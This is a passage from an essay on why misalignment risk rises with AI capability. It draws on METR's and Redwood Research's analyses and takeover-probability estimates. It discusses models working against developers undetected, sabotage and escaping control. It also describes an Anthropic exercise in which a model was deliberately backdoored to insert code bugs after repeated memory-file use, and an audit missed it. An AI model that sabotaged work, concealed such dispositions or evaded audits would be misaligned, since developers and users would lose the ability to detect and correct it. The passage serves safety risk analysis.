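The review was relatively lightweight and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions before publication.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, an unexpected jump in ability would remove the main reason for thinking that these models were safe, even if they acquired no new goals. The safety margin may already have been narrow in one important field, the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in that field.

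### Why the risk rises with capability

More capable models may be riskier for several reasons, and not all of them involve the models' dispositions. Redwood Research studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, and its *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes three of these reasons.

| Why risk rises | How it works | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misalignment becomes more likely | Models get better at reasoning that people can't read, so they are more likely to work against their developers undetected | The system's dispositions |
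| People rely on models more | Companies give them more access and check less of their work | The system's opportunities |
| Gaining power becomes easier | Models get better at sabotage, at escaping control and at competing with humans afterwards | The system's abilities |

The change in dispositions is the most serious challenge to the view that developers learn nothing about a model's goals from an unexpected ability. If serious misalignment becomes more likely as models improve, a capability surprise is also evidence about dispositions. But the claim that misalignment becomes more likely is a prediction about how training will work, and developers can't infer it from the ability itself. Redwood Research expects future gains to come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks. If the gains came from other methods, or models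 continued to reason in text that people could follow, the link between capability and misalignment would be weaker.

How a model's opportunities change depends on people. A company that finds its model unexpectedly good at managing servers will probably let it manage more of them and check its work less often. A misaligned model could then do more damage even if its goals and skills stayed the same.

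Redwood gives estimates for a company that makes no special effort to handle hidden misalignment. It considers AI that triples the speed of AI research about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to 25% for AI just capable enough to do all of the research. These are one researcher's guesses, and Redwood calls them very uncertain. The increase from 0.25% to 25% combines all three reasons, so we can't tell how much of it comes from worse dispositions.

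Redwood also expects serious misalignment to become plausible, with a chance above 5%, well before models have enough ability and access for the overall risk to be high. In between, models might be misaligned but still safe because they are too weak to do much harm. Developers in that period would be relying on this weakness, whether they knew it or not, and would be very vulnerable to unexpected capabilities.

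### A chance that nobody can put at zero

When a new capability means we can no longer argue that a system is safe because it is unable to do serious harm, this matters to misalignment only if there is some chance that the system has bad dispositions. The argument from a lost safety margin therefore also depends on a premise about dispositions, though a much weaker one than the claim that the system has a bad goal.

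The premise is so weak that it is hard to deny. Nobody can yet put the chance at zero, even the companies with the strongest incentive to do so. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and reached a similar conclusion, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is much less reassuring about a stronger model.

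An alignment audit can miss a model's bad disposition. In one Anthropic exercise, researchers deliberately trained a model that would insert bugs into code only after someone had used it several times with the same memory file. Anthropic's audit did not detect this tendency. The exercise does not show how often ordinary training produces such tendencies.

The chance that a system has a catastrophic disposition could be above zero but still too small to matter. If the system is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and its safeguards would fail half the time, a developer that wants to keep the risk below one in 10,000 has to show that this chance is below one in 5,000. No developer can credibly support a figure that low, because there are no settled methods for measuring such dispositions. For the same reason, neither critics who think the chance is lower than that nor people who think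 it is 20% can demonstrate their estimates.
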